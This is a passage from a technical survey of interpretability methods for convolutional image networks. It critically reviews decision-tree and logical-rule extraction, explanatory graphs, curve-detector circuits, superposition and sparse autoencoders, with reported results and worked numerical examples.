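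A node near the root covers many images with one short explanation, and a node further down covers fewer but fits them better. For VGG-16 on the CUB birds, with all 200 species treated as one category, the CNN was 96.5% accurate. The tree's results depended on the level:

| Level | Nodes | Accuracy | Match with filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 91.5% | 0.21 |
| 5th | 32 | 92.2% | 0.26 |
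| 10th | 64 | 88.3% | 0.28 |
| 100th | 430 | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Leaves | one per image | 85.3% | 1.00 |

The last column compares the node's contributions w∘x with the image's own g∘x, using an overlap score like IoU. With five nodes, the explanation is short enough to read but gets most of the distribution over filters wrong. The leaves score 1.00 by definition, because a leaf's w is the image's own g. Accuracy is lowest at the leaves because the method is designed to find what images of the category have in common and makes little use of other images.

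VGG-16 was the hardest case. For the other three networks, the match at the second level was 0.40 to 0.47. The trees for AlexNet and VGG-S were at most half a point less accurate than the networks, and the tree for VGG-M was 1.2 points more accurate.

Totals for whole parts may be more reliable than the figures for single filters. Zhang and colleagues removed all activity from the filters for one part, measured the change in the score, and compared it with the tree's estimate. For birds, the average error at the second level was 1.3% of the mean score. But their formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. They also assigned every bird filter to the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail), so a filter for wings would count towards one of those.

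Unlike a soft decision tree, this tree depends on the network's internals, so rotating the top convolutional layer would change both x and g. But it explains only how the fully connected layers combine the filters. The tree might attribute 60% of a score to the head, but it does not show how thirteen or more convolutional layers detected a head. It also does not suit ResNets because it relies on the filter loss.

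### Neural-backed decision trees

A tree can also be built from the last-layer weights of a network that distinguishes many classes. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, call this tree of classes a neural-backed decision tree. The last layer has one weight vector per class. A clustering algorithm repeatedly joins the most similar vectors until all the classes form one tree, and each inner node receives the average of the vectors below it.

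At every node, a softmax over the children's scores gives the probability of each branch. A class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the tree chooses the most probable class. Averaging scores gives the same result as computing a score from averaged weights, so the tree can be computed from the class scores alone.

Suppose the scores are 4 for cat, 0 for dog, 3.2 for ship and 2.8 for plane. The ordinary network predicts "cat". In the tree, the animals average 2 and the vehicles 3, so the vehicle branch has a probability of 0.73. Multiplying each branch's probability by the class probabilities within it gives 0.73·0.60 = 0.44 for ship and 0.27·0.98 = 0.26 for cat, so the tree predicts "ship".

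To reduce such conflicts, Wan and colleagues train the network further with a loss that also penalises errors in the tree's probabilities:

L = βₜ·CE(network's prediction, label) + ωₜ·CE(tree's prediction, label),

where CE is cross-entropy. The weight ωₜ grows during training, because the tree means little while the class weights are still poor. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

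| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree without the extra loss | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree with the extra loss | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Network with the extra loss | 76.96% | 66.55% |

The tree matches or beats the original network only after this training, which also improves the network itself. Compared with the retrained network, the tree is slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points less accurate on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, a tree based on an EfficientNet reached 76.60% accuracy, compared with 77.23% for the original network. Without the extra loss, the tree describes an ordinary network poorly, so the explanations apply to the retrained model, as with B-cosification.

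### Naming and testing the nodes

Clustering produces groups without names, so Wan and colleagues name each node using WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns. They choose the most specific term that covers all the classes below the node, such as "mammal" for cat and dog. To test each name, they collect images of classes that the network never saw in training, pass them through the node, and count how many take the branch that the name predicts.

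For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a node named "animal or vehicle" sent 80% to 95% of the images from each new class down the correct branch. With a smaller network and 71 classes from TinyImageNet, the figure was 74.8%. Inferring the group from the ordinary network's answer gave 66.1%. A node separating carnivores from hoofed animals reached only 67.8%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Nodes can also respond to the background. In one tree, 88% of seashore photographs ended up among vehicles on a blue background, mostly as ships, although they showed no vehicle. WordNet has no terms for groups such as "things in water" or "cylindrical things". In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), Wan and colleagues could name every node for CIFAR-10 but only some for ImageNet. A less accurate network, ResNet-10, grouped frogs, cats and aeroplanes together.

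*ConceptTree* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, chooses the concept names before learning a layer that scores each concept. Each node of the tree tests whether one concept's score exceeds a learned threshold. Every test therefore has a name, but this does not prevent leakage, because a single threshold on the "red wings" score would separate the two species in the earlier example.

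Wan and colleagues also tested whether the trees help people find errors. Participants saw three predictions and had to identify the one that was wrong. They chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses when shown all of the tree's decisions except the last, compared with 87 of 600 when shown heat maps and class probabilities. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the heat maps misled people and the trees helped only a little. One reason the trees didn't help more is that about 37% of their errors occurred at the final decision, which participants did not see.

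In another survey, participants classified photographs too blurred to recognise. They could see the tree's answer with its decisions and the original network's answer with a heat map, and the two answers always differed. Participants agreed with the tree 52% of the time and with the network 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but the two models were right equally often, for 30% of the photographs. The tree's explanations were more plausible, and participants followed them even when the explanations were wrong.

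The whole tree can be computed from the class scores, so a decision such as "animal, mammal, cat" does not show that the network first recognised an animal. The convolutional layers have already run before the first node. Aytekin similarly objects that methods that replace only the last layer let people judge a decision but do not give the complete reasoning behind it.

### When a network contains a small tree

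Distillation can use a network's weights as well as its outputs. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks when this makes it possible to extract a decision tree efficiently. The algorithm receives sample inputs and the network f with its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a tree g that disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs. Boix-Adserà assumes that the network already computes a small decision tree over yes-or-no inputs, though its weights do not show the tree.

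If the algorithm can only query the network for answers, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. It becomes easier if the network's activations represent the tree's intermediate steps. For every path S from the root, let AND_S(x) be 1 if the input passes all the tests on that path and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that some vector w_S of limited length satisfies

w_S·φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x,

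where φ(x) is the list of all the network's inner activations. In other words, a linear function can read each partial path from the activations.

The algorithm starts with the empty path and adds one test at a time. After each addition, it fits a linear function to check whether the activations represent the new path, and discards the path if they don't. It then combines the remaining paths into the tree that agrees best with the network. Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of paths can pass this check, which keeps the search manageable. The running time is polynomial if all inputs are equally likely, but for other distributions it can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

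To test the method, Boix-Adserà trained five-layer ResNets to imitate random trees with 100 binary inputs. With a large enough search, the algorithm recovered trees that matched the originals on every input for depths 2 to 4. At depth 5, four of the five recovered trees matched on every input and the other matched on 97% of inputs. The search had checked only about 0.02% of the possible paths.

Unlike soft decision trees, this method ties the tree to the network's inner layers. But the linear functions show only that the activations contain the intermediate results, not that later layers use them. Ablation is one way to check whether they do. The method also needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, and a single pixel gives little information about what a photograph shows. Boix-Adserà notes that networks can learn functions that no small tree represents, so there may be no small tree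 to extract.

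## Logical rules extracted from filters

A rule such as "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed" is easy to read and dispute. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks, mostly shallow ones, since the late 1980s. Newer methods for CNNs use conditions based on whether filters are on or off, instead of on single pixels.

### From feature maps to bits

Two systems, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi's *ERIC* (2020) and Padalkar, Wang and Gupta's *NeSyFOLD* (2024), follow almost the same procedure. Both start from a trained VGG-16:

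1. Pass the training images through the network and record every feature map in the top convolutional layer.
2. Reduce each map to one number, its norm, which measures how strongly the filter responded overall.
3. Give each filter a threshold. The filter counts as on for an image if its norm is above the threshold, and as off otherwise.
4. Learn rules that predict the class from these bits.
5. Name the filters that appear in the rules.

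ERIC uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. NeSyFOLD uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives more weight to concentrated responses. A map with a single 4 and a map with four 1s both have an ℓ1 norm of 4, but their ℓ2 norms are 4 and 2. Neither norm records where in the image the filter responded.

ERIC's threshold is the filter's mean norm over the training images. NeSyFOLD's is

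θ = 0.6 · mean + 0.7 · standard deviation.

Suppose a filter has norms of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four images. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.87, so θ = 1.8 + 1.31 = 3.11. Only the last image switches the filter on. A fifth image with a norm of 3.2 would get the same bit as the image with 6, but a different bit from the image with 3.

NeSyFOLD can also count a filter as "on" when its response is below average. If the standard deviation is less than about 57% of the mean, the threshold lies below the mean, and the filter may be on for more than half of all images.

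### Rules with exceptions

ERIC grows a decision tree over the bits and turns each path into a rule. NeSyFOLD uses the FOLD-SE-M algorithm, which learns default rules with exceptions. The textbook example of such a rule is that a bird flies unless it is a penguin.

FOLD-SE-M adds conditions to a rule until it covers many images of the class and few others. To find exceptions, it then swaps the two groups and looks for a rule that covers the images included by mistake. Suppose the bathtub filter is on in 90 photographs of bathrooms and 10 of bedrooms. The default rule "bathroom if bathtub" is wrong for 10 of the 100. If the bed filter is on in nine of the 10 bedrooms and none of the bathrooms, "bathroom if bathtub and not bed" covers 91 images and is wrong for one.

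The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class. For any image, a logic solver can print the conditions that led to the classification. Padalkar and colleagues also suggest writing rules by hand for classes the network was not trained on, such as "beach if sand and water", but they did not test this.

NeSyFOLD's rules replace everything after the last convolutional layer. Like Frosst and Hinton's tree, they explain the new model's answers, but not necessarily the original network's.

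### Naming the filters

Townsend and colleagues named filters by looking at the ten images with the highest norms. Some names were easy to choose, such as "crowd" for a filter that responded to streets full of people. Others were guesses, such as "grey" for one filter and "trees misc" for another whose images had no obvious common feature beyond the forest.

NeSyFOLD automates this step with photographs in which people have outlined every object. It takes a filter's ten strongest images, keeps only the region where the feature map is active, and scores each concept by

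(pixels of the concept inside the region) / (pixels in the region).

It then adds each concept's scores over the ten images and scales the totals to sum to 1. The name includes every concept whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets, door".

Padalkar and colleagues call this score an IoU, but it divides by the active region instead of the union. In the earlier example of a unit active on 50 pixels, 30 of them on a lamp that covers 100, Network Dissection's score was 0.25 and this one is 0.6. Missing most of an object no longer lowers a filter's score. But walls and floors fill so much of an indoor photograph that they can get a high score for almost any active region.

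To check the names, the researchers looked at test images that the rules classified correctly and counted a name as right if at least one of its concepts was visible in the active region. Wider margins necessarily improved the result, because they make names longer and a longer name has more chances to be right. The names come from extreme activations, as Network Dissection's do, but the rules also use images barely above the threshold.

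### Training a few strong filters per class

Rule sets extracted from an ordinary CNN are long and hard to read because many filters respond to the same thing. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi's *Elite BackProp* (2021) trains the network to rely on a few filters for each class.

During training, the method adds up each filter's average activation over the images of a class. The K filters with the highest totals are the elite of that class. Every other filter incurs a penalty when it responds to an image of the class, equal to its activation multiplied by

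(its own total) / (total of the K-th filter).

With K = 2 and totals of 10, 8, 6 and 2, the multipliers are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The filter ranked just below the elite receives the largest penalty, which widens the gap between the elite and the rest. A filter can belong to the elite of several classes, so the same tree detector can be used for both forest roads and highways.

Kasioumis and colleagues then fitted decision trees to the filter bits. On three kinds of road scene, the tree's fidelity rose from 82.4% to 89.9%, and the number of filters it used fell from 44 to 12. On six kinds of animal, the number of filters fell from 54 to 26 and fidelity rose from 57.7% to 72.7%, so the tree still disagreed with its network on more than a quarter of the images. The networks also became slightly more accurate.

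### How well the rules match the network

Padalkar and colleagues compared ERIC with NeSyFOLD, with and without Elite BackProp. Each cell gives accuracy, fidelity and the size of the rule set, measured as the total number of conditions.

| Task | CNN accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 |
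| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 81%, 82%, 118 | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 63%, 65%, 171 | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 36%, 39%, 208 | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

ERIC's code is proprietary, so its figures come from its own papers and are for separately trained networks. The accuracy advantage is small in most rows, but the rule sets are clearly shorter.

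The rules are a fair summary of the network when there are two kinds of room. With ten, their predictions differ from the network's on more than half of the images, so a rule that fits a particular photograph may have little to do with the network's answer. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds, because more classes require more filters and each filter loses information when its output is reduced to a single bit.

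The number of classes can't fully explain how well the rules perform, since they did much better on 43 traffic signs than on ten rooms. The researchers point to the signs' sharp edges, which make good filters easier to learn. Similarity between classes probably matters too. NeSyFOLD's fidelity was 94% on desert roads, forest roads and streets, but 83% on desert roads, driveways and highways. The ten rooms include an office, a home office and a conference room, which contain much the same furniture. A network can tell them apart by how strongly the same filters respond, but that information is lost when the responses are reduced to bits.

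Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) continued the work on reducing the loss in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, training sparse filters for particular classes to make the rules more accurate. A recent review, Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still uses the combination of NeSyFOLD and Elite BackProp as its example of rule extraction from CNNs.

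### Rules across several layers

ERIC's main experiments used five kinds of road scene, three at a time. Averaged over the ten possible combinations, the networks were 87.9% accurate on test images and the rules were 78.3% accurate. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points. The most accurate set of rules had 25 rules, used 33 of the layer's 512 filters and reached 90.3%, compared with 94.7% for the network.

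One of these rules was "street if crowd and no grass". It works when the only alternatives are desert and forest roads, though it would be a poor general definition of a street. Townsend and colleagues also show three photographs that the rules and the network misclassified in the same way, including a forest road with people and no grass that both classified as a street. These shared errors are consistent with the rules capturing something the network does, but three chosen examples are weak evidence.

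They then tried to extend the rules downwards. For each filter in layer 13, the top convolutional layer, they learned rules that predict its bit from the bits in layer 12, and so on down to layer 8. To classify an image, the program reads the lowest layer's bits from the network and works out all the others with the rules, treating a filter as off unless some rule switches it on.

Accuracy fell with every layer added, presumably because each layer brought more thresholds and its errors carried into the layers above. The program grew exponentially, even though Townsend and colleagues had made the rules coarser to prevent this. They could chain rules from the middle of the network to its output, but the chain was less accurate and much longer than rules for the top layer alone.

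### M-of-N rules

ERIC's difficulty might lie in the kind of rule. "A and B and not C" is a poor description of a unit that adds up evidence, because many different combinations of inputs can activate it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, therefore used M-of-N rules, an older form that requires any M of N conditions to hold. For example,

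H if 2 of {A, B, not C}

means that unit H is on if A and B hold, or A and not C, or B and not C. Such a rule is itself a simple artificial neuron, in which every condition has the same weight and M is the threshold.

To explain a unit, their method sorts its inputs by the size of their weights, turns each into a condition, and negates those with negative weights. It then tries every M for the first N conditions, for every N, and keeps the rule with the lowest value of

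L = E + β·C.

E is the share of inputs on which the rule gets the unit's state wrong, C is the rule's complexity, and β is the weight given to complexity. C depends on how long the rule would be without the M-of-N shorthand. A 2-of-3 rule stands for three combinations of two conditions, so its length is 6, while a 5-of-10 rule stands for 252 combinations of five, so its length is 1,260. C is the logarithm of this length divided by the logarithm of the greatest possible length, so it is at most 1.

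Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested this on small CNNs for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 units and a softmax layer. They explained each layer separately, taking its inputs from the network itself, so mistakes could not build up as they did in ERIC.

The rules worked well for the softmax layer of the networks trained to classify. These are the results for three datasets with a moderate price on complexity (β = 0.1):

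| Dataset | Complexity | Agreement with the softmax units |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.06 | 98.8% |

Some of these rules used only 3 of the 128 units. In the earlier layers, the researchers found no rules that were both short and accurate enough. The fully connected layer was worse than the convolutional ones. Allowing longer rules did not remove the error.

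Their explanation is that many inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but matter together. Suppose a unit switches on when its weighted sum exceeds 4. It has three inputs with a weight of 3 and a hundred with a weight of 0.05, and each input is either 0 or 1. The large weights alone suggest the rule "2 of 3", because one strong input gives 3 and two give 6. But if 40 of the weak inputs are active, they add 2, so one strong input is enough, and no short rule can include all the weak inputs.

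This is close to what Frosst and Hinton argued when they gave up on interpreting hidden units, and it is one of the few direct tests of their argument. In the second layer of one network, rules of medium complexity were wrong 6.6% of the time, which may look tolerable for a single unit. If an explanation depends on five such units and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.934⁵, or about 71%.

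The result is limited because the networks were tiny and the search considers only M-of-N rules with the inputs in order of weight, so better rules may exist. Units with a saturating activation function (tanh) had simpler rules than ReLU units. When the researchers first trained the lower layers to reconstruct the image and then added a softmax layer, even the softmax layer had no accurate rules.

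High agreement in the softmax layer also depends on the test images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images, with small changes designed to fool the digit network, and the network classified none of them correctly. The most complex M-of-N rules for the output layer classified 376 correctly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez present this as a possible defence against attacks, but the rules fail as an explanation of the network because they disagreed with it on at least 37.6% of these images.

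The result implies that someone could correctly name a unit in the middle of a network, such as one in layer 7, and all the units that feed it, and still find no short rule connecting them. A readable description may still exist in other terms, such as directions that combine many units.

### NeuroLogic and later methods

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extracted rules from a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, far more than ERIC or NeSyFOLD had attempted. For each class, they chose the 15 inputs to the output layer that contributed most to its score. Each of these inputs is the average of one feature map. They set its threshold t to maximise

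purity(t) = (share of the class at or above t) + (share of other images below t).

If 80% of the garbage trucks and 5% of the other images reach the threshold, the purity is 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75, out of a possible 2. Every image of the class then gives a pattern of 15 bits, and the rule for the class is all the patterns that occur, joined by "or".

The rules were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network. That is a small loss for 1,000 classes, but each class had 236 patterns on average, or about 236,000 in total. Geng and colleagues also give shorter rules, whose features they named by hand after finding which image regions switched each feature off when masked. The rule "nose and ears and legs" covered all 892 images of English springers, a breed of spaniel, but they do not report how many images of other breeds it covered. Every dog has a nose, ears and legs, so if the rule distinguishes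 springers from other breeds, the features must detect something more specific than their names.

NeuroLogic explains only the output layer of the ResNet, where Odense and d'Avila Garcez had also found good rules, so it does not overturn their negative result. Geng and colleagues went further inside a fully connected network for handwritten digits, where they used rules based on the first hidden layer to replace the rest of the network. The rules reached 89.38% accuracy on test images, compared with 97.64% for the network, and needed about 1,637 patterns per class. Describing the features in terms of pixels lowered accuracy to 83.44%. A later version of the method can use any layer, but it was tested on small tables of data and a language model, not on CNNs.

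In *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group started from single predictions instead. The method sorts the inputs to the output layer by their contribution to the predicted class and adds them one at a time until that class has the highest score. For ResNet-50, the median number of inputs needed was one.

A feature can be enough to produce an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose three features contribute 5, 4 and 1 to class A, and 2, 1 and 1 to class B. The first feature alone gives A by 5 to 2, and so do the other two together. An explanation that shows only the first feature leaves out the other two, which would have produced the same answer without it.

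VisionLogic tests what each selected feature responds to by blurring parts of the image until the feature's activation falls below its threshold. It then shows the blurred region as evidence. These regions revealed polysemantic features, such as one that responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can also switch a feature off by making the image look unnatural.

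In a test of the explanations, 465 people studied examples and then predicted a model's answers on new images. On a task with huskies and wolves, designed to reveal a bias, participants who saw explanations were right 91.0% of the time by the last session, compared with 70.3% for those who saw none. For two species of fox, the explanations did not help (82.9% with them, 84.1% without).

Other researchers change the network to suit the rules. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, add a layer of sparse on-off concept units, because transformers have no filters to serve as separate detectors. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that any rule extracted after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". Its networks consist of units that correspond to logical formulas. If every unit meets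 the required condition, the formula and the network are the same function; otherwise, the formula approximates the network with a measurable error.

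## Graphs and sparse features that connect the layers

Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no short rules linking the units in the middle of a CNN to the units that feed them. A graph can describe looser connections than a rule can, such as one pattern usually appearing just above another. Other researchers use the network's weights as the connections and look for better units to connect.

### Splitting filters into part patterns

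A filter in a high layer may respond to a horse's head in one place and its neck in another. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, separate these responses without using part labels or changing the network. Each node of their explanatory graph is a part pattern, one of the things a particular filter responds to. Edges connect it to patterns in the layer above.

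The method relies on the layout of the object. If a peak in a feature map comes from a real part, it should keep a stable position relative to patterns in the layer above. A peak caused by background noise should not. Let μ_V be the usual position of pattern V, and μ_V′ that of a related pattern V′ in the layer above. If V′ appears at p_V′ in a new image, V should appear near

μ_V − μ_V′ + p_V′.

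Suppose an ear pattern usually lies at (60, 30) and a face pattern at (80, 50). If the face appears at (100, 55), the ear should be near (60 − 80 + 100, 30 − 50 + 55) = (80, 35). The model centers a bell-shaped probability distribution on this point and combines the predictions of 15 related patterns.

It then treats each filter's feature map as a mixture of patterns. The probability of activity at position p is

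P(p) = Σ_V P(V) · P(p | V, positions in the layer above),

where the sum runs over the filter's patterns and one extra component that absorbs noise. Stronger activations count for more. Zhang and colleagues fit the graph from the top down:

1. Fit the patterns of the top convolutional layer. There is no layer above, so each pattern simply has a usual position in the image.
2. Locate these patterns in every training image, at the positions that best combine strong activity with the expected place.
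3. In the next layer down, give the patterns random starting positions and compute how likely each one is to account for each activation.
4. Move each pattern towards the activations it probably accounts for, and choose the 15 upper patterns that best predict its position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twenty times, locate the new patterns in the images, and continue with the layer below.

This alternation between assigning activations and updating patterns is called expectation-maximisation.

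For VGG-16, the graph covers four convolutional layers of 512 filters each, with 40 patterns per filter in the lower two and 20 in the upper two. That makes about 61,000 nodes. Zhang and colleagues drew only 1% of the nodes and 10% of their edges. The graph is too large for a reader to understand as a whole, though it can be used to look up single patterns.

### How well the patterns follow parts

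Human raters found that a pattern's strongest matches showed the same part more consistently than a whole filter's did. The patterns also had lower location instability, the measure of how much a detector's position varies relative to landmarks on the animal. These are the results for birds:

| Network | Whole filters | Part patterns |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
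| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| Encoder of an image generator (VAE-GAN) | 0.194 | 0.107 |

For VGG-16, the drop is from about 44 to 20 pixels in a 224×224 image. The method also works on ResNets, for which the filter loss was unsuitable. But the comparison favours the graph, because its training selects patterns for stable positions and because the test used the 500 highest-scoring patterns out of tens of thousands, while a layer of VGG-16 has only 512 filters to choose from.

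Zhang and colleagues also used the patterns to find animals' heads after marking the head in only three images per category. They linked the patterns to the marked heads with an And-Or graph, a hierarchy in which some nodes combine all their children and others choose between alternatives. On the CUB birds, the predicted head position was on average 0.086 from the true position on a normalised scale. The average distance for Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector trained on the same three heads, was 0.413 at best.

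A comparison with an earlier method is more informative, because that method used the same kind of And-Or graph but chose its patterns using part labels. It scored 0.092 on the birds, and the two methods were almost equal on Pascal-Part (0.1765 and 0.1767). The explanatory graph therefore removes the need for part labels when choosing patterns, but most of its lead over the object detector probably comes from the And-Or graph.

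The edges are the weakest part of the explanation because they are based on whether two patterns keep a stable distance, not on the network's weights. A horse's ear and face keep a stable distance on any horse, so the graph could connect them even if the upper filter did not use the lower one. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a "rough representation" of the CNN.

### Clusters of activity as visual words

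Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2020), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, group the activity of all the filters in a layer instead of splitting each one. A layer with 512 filters outputs a vector of 512 values at every position. The method clusters these vectors into "visual words". For example, one word might cover the positions where the layer responds to foliage. In the output layer, each predicted class is a word.

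To connect two layers, the method counts how often each lower word appears in the receptive field of each upper word. It then explains an upper word s by ranking the lower words t:

score(t) = Q · log [P(t | s) / P(t)].

Q is the number of times t appears beneath s in the images under study, P(t | s) is its usual share of the positions beneath s, and P(t) is its share of all positions. A leaf word might appear 10 times and usually fill 20% of the positions beneath s, but only 5% of all positions. Its score is 10 · ln 4 = 13.9. A sky word that appears 30 times, with shares of 33% and 30%, scores only 30 · ln 1.1 = 2.9, because it is almost as common across all positions as beneath s. The algorithm keeps the few words with the highest scores, explains them using words from the layer below, and repeats this process down the network.

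For VGG-16 and the class "pineapple", the graph shows three words in each of four layers. Konforti and colleagues named one of the top words "grassy head" and traced it to a vegetation word, which came from green textures and diagonal lines. They also examined a pineapple photograph that the network had classified as a swing. The main words behind this classification were a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope shape came from isolated vertical lines further down.

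This explanation of the mistake is plausible, since swings hang from ropes. Removing the rope activity and checking whether the answer changes would test its faithfulness, but Konforti and colleagues do not report doing this. The score also treats neighbouring positions as independent although their receptive fields overlap, so one rope can count as many separate pieces of evidence.

The words depend partly on the labels. Konforti and colleagues trained the clusters to predict the true class because this gave better accuracy than fitting the activity alone. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier using 50 words from the last convolutional layer of a small ResNet came close to the network's error of 8.8%. The words therefore retain most of the class information, but the network may use that information in a different form.

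### Reading the weights between units

Both kinds of graph infer connections from things that occur together, but the network's actual connections are its weights. Someone who knows what two connected units detect can interpret the weight between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit. They looked for circuits in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet.

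Their main example is a family of ten units in an early layer that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. These curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors one layer down. Each pair is linked by a 5×5 grid of weights. A simplified version for a curve shaped like an arch might be:

```
from the same        from the opposite
orientation          orientation
0  2  0               0 -2  0
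2  0  2              -2  0 -2
0  0  0               0  0  0
```

If the simple detector for the same orientation outputs 1 at all three points of the arch, the later unit receives 6. If the detector for the opposite orientation also outputs 1 at one of these points, the total falls to 4. The real weights along the curve are likewise positive for similar orientations and negative for opposite ones.

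Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Four concern the units' responses:

- Synthetic images optimised to activate a unit show curves.
- So do the photographs that activate it most.
- Drawn curves activate it only near the expected orientation.
- When a photograph rotates, one unit's response fades as the next one's grows.

The other three concern the weights. The weights can be read as a method for detecting curves, later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected, and curve detectors with weights set by hand behave similarly.

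*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports the detailed tests. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a unit had responded. Strong responses matched the curve labels well. But the unit was active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak ones had no obvious curve. When cases were weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors, including curves too subtle to notice, and to misfires on noisy images. Drawn curves gave cleaner results, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above average, although tiny changes in orientation or curvature could alter the response sharply.

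The hand-set weights are stronger evidence than the synthetic images, which helped people little in the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues found that their artificial curve detectors and the learned ones responded similarly to drawn curves over a range of sizes and orientations. This shows that the described method is enough to detect curves. The learned units may also do other things, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Such weak inputs also made the M-of-N rules fail.

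Circuits can span several layers. One that recognises dogs' heads has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over three layers before later units combine them. Tracing such circuits by hand is slow, and the curve detectors alone took months. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* automates this by pruning connections to leave a circuit for one category. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the full network's score on a test of how well a circuit can replace the original output unit. The score peaked at 188% of the full network's with a median of 13.3% of the connections. The proposed reason is that pruning removes competing pathways. If so, the pruned circuit leaves out part of what the network does.

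### More features than units

A car detector in a later layer of InceptionV1 shows a limit of reading circuits one unit at a time. Its weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheels in the lower part. But the next layer has no equally clear car detector, and the car unit's output goes to several units that mainly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues call this superposition. More generally, superposition means that a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Each feature then corresponds to a direction (a particular mixture of units), and the directions can't all be perpendicular.

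For example, two units can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. This interference matters little if the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs.

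In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into five values and then recover them. A linear network kept only the five most important features. A network with a ReLU did the same when the features were usually active, but stored more than five when they were rarely active. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this applies to real networks.

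Superposition makes units polysemantic, but units can be polysemantic without it, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. For example, the random rotation of AlexNet in the Network Dissection experiments mixed concepts across units without adding new ones.

If two connected units in a circuit each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them matter.

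### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional layers

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the mixed units. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer, and it approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is present. There are several times as many features as units. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, so that only a few features are active at once.

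If x = (3, 4) and b = 0, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce x with strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces x with strength 5, so the penalty is smaller with this one feature. If many images give activations along that line, the autoencoder will probably learn the direction, even though it doesn't correspond to either unit alone.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. Gorton sampled activation vectors at ten positions per ImageNet photograph and trained on about 5 billion of them. Because most positions show little more than background, Gorton chose positions with strong activity more often. For the layer with the curve detectors, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as inputs.

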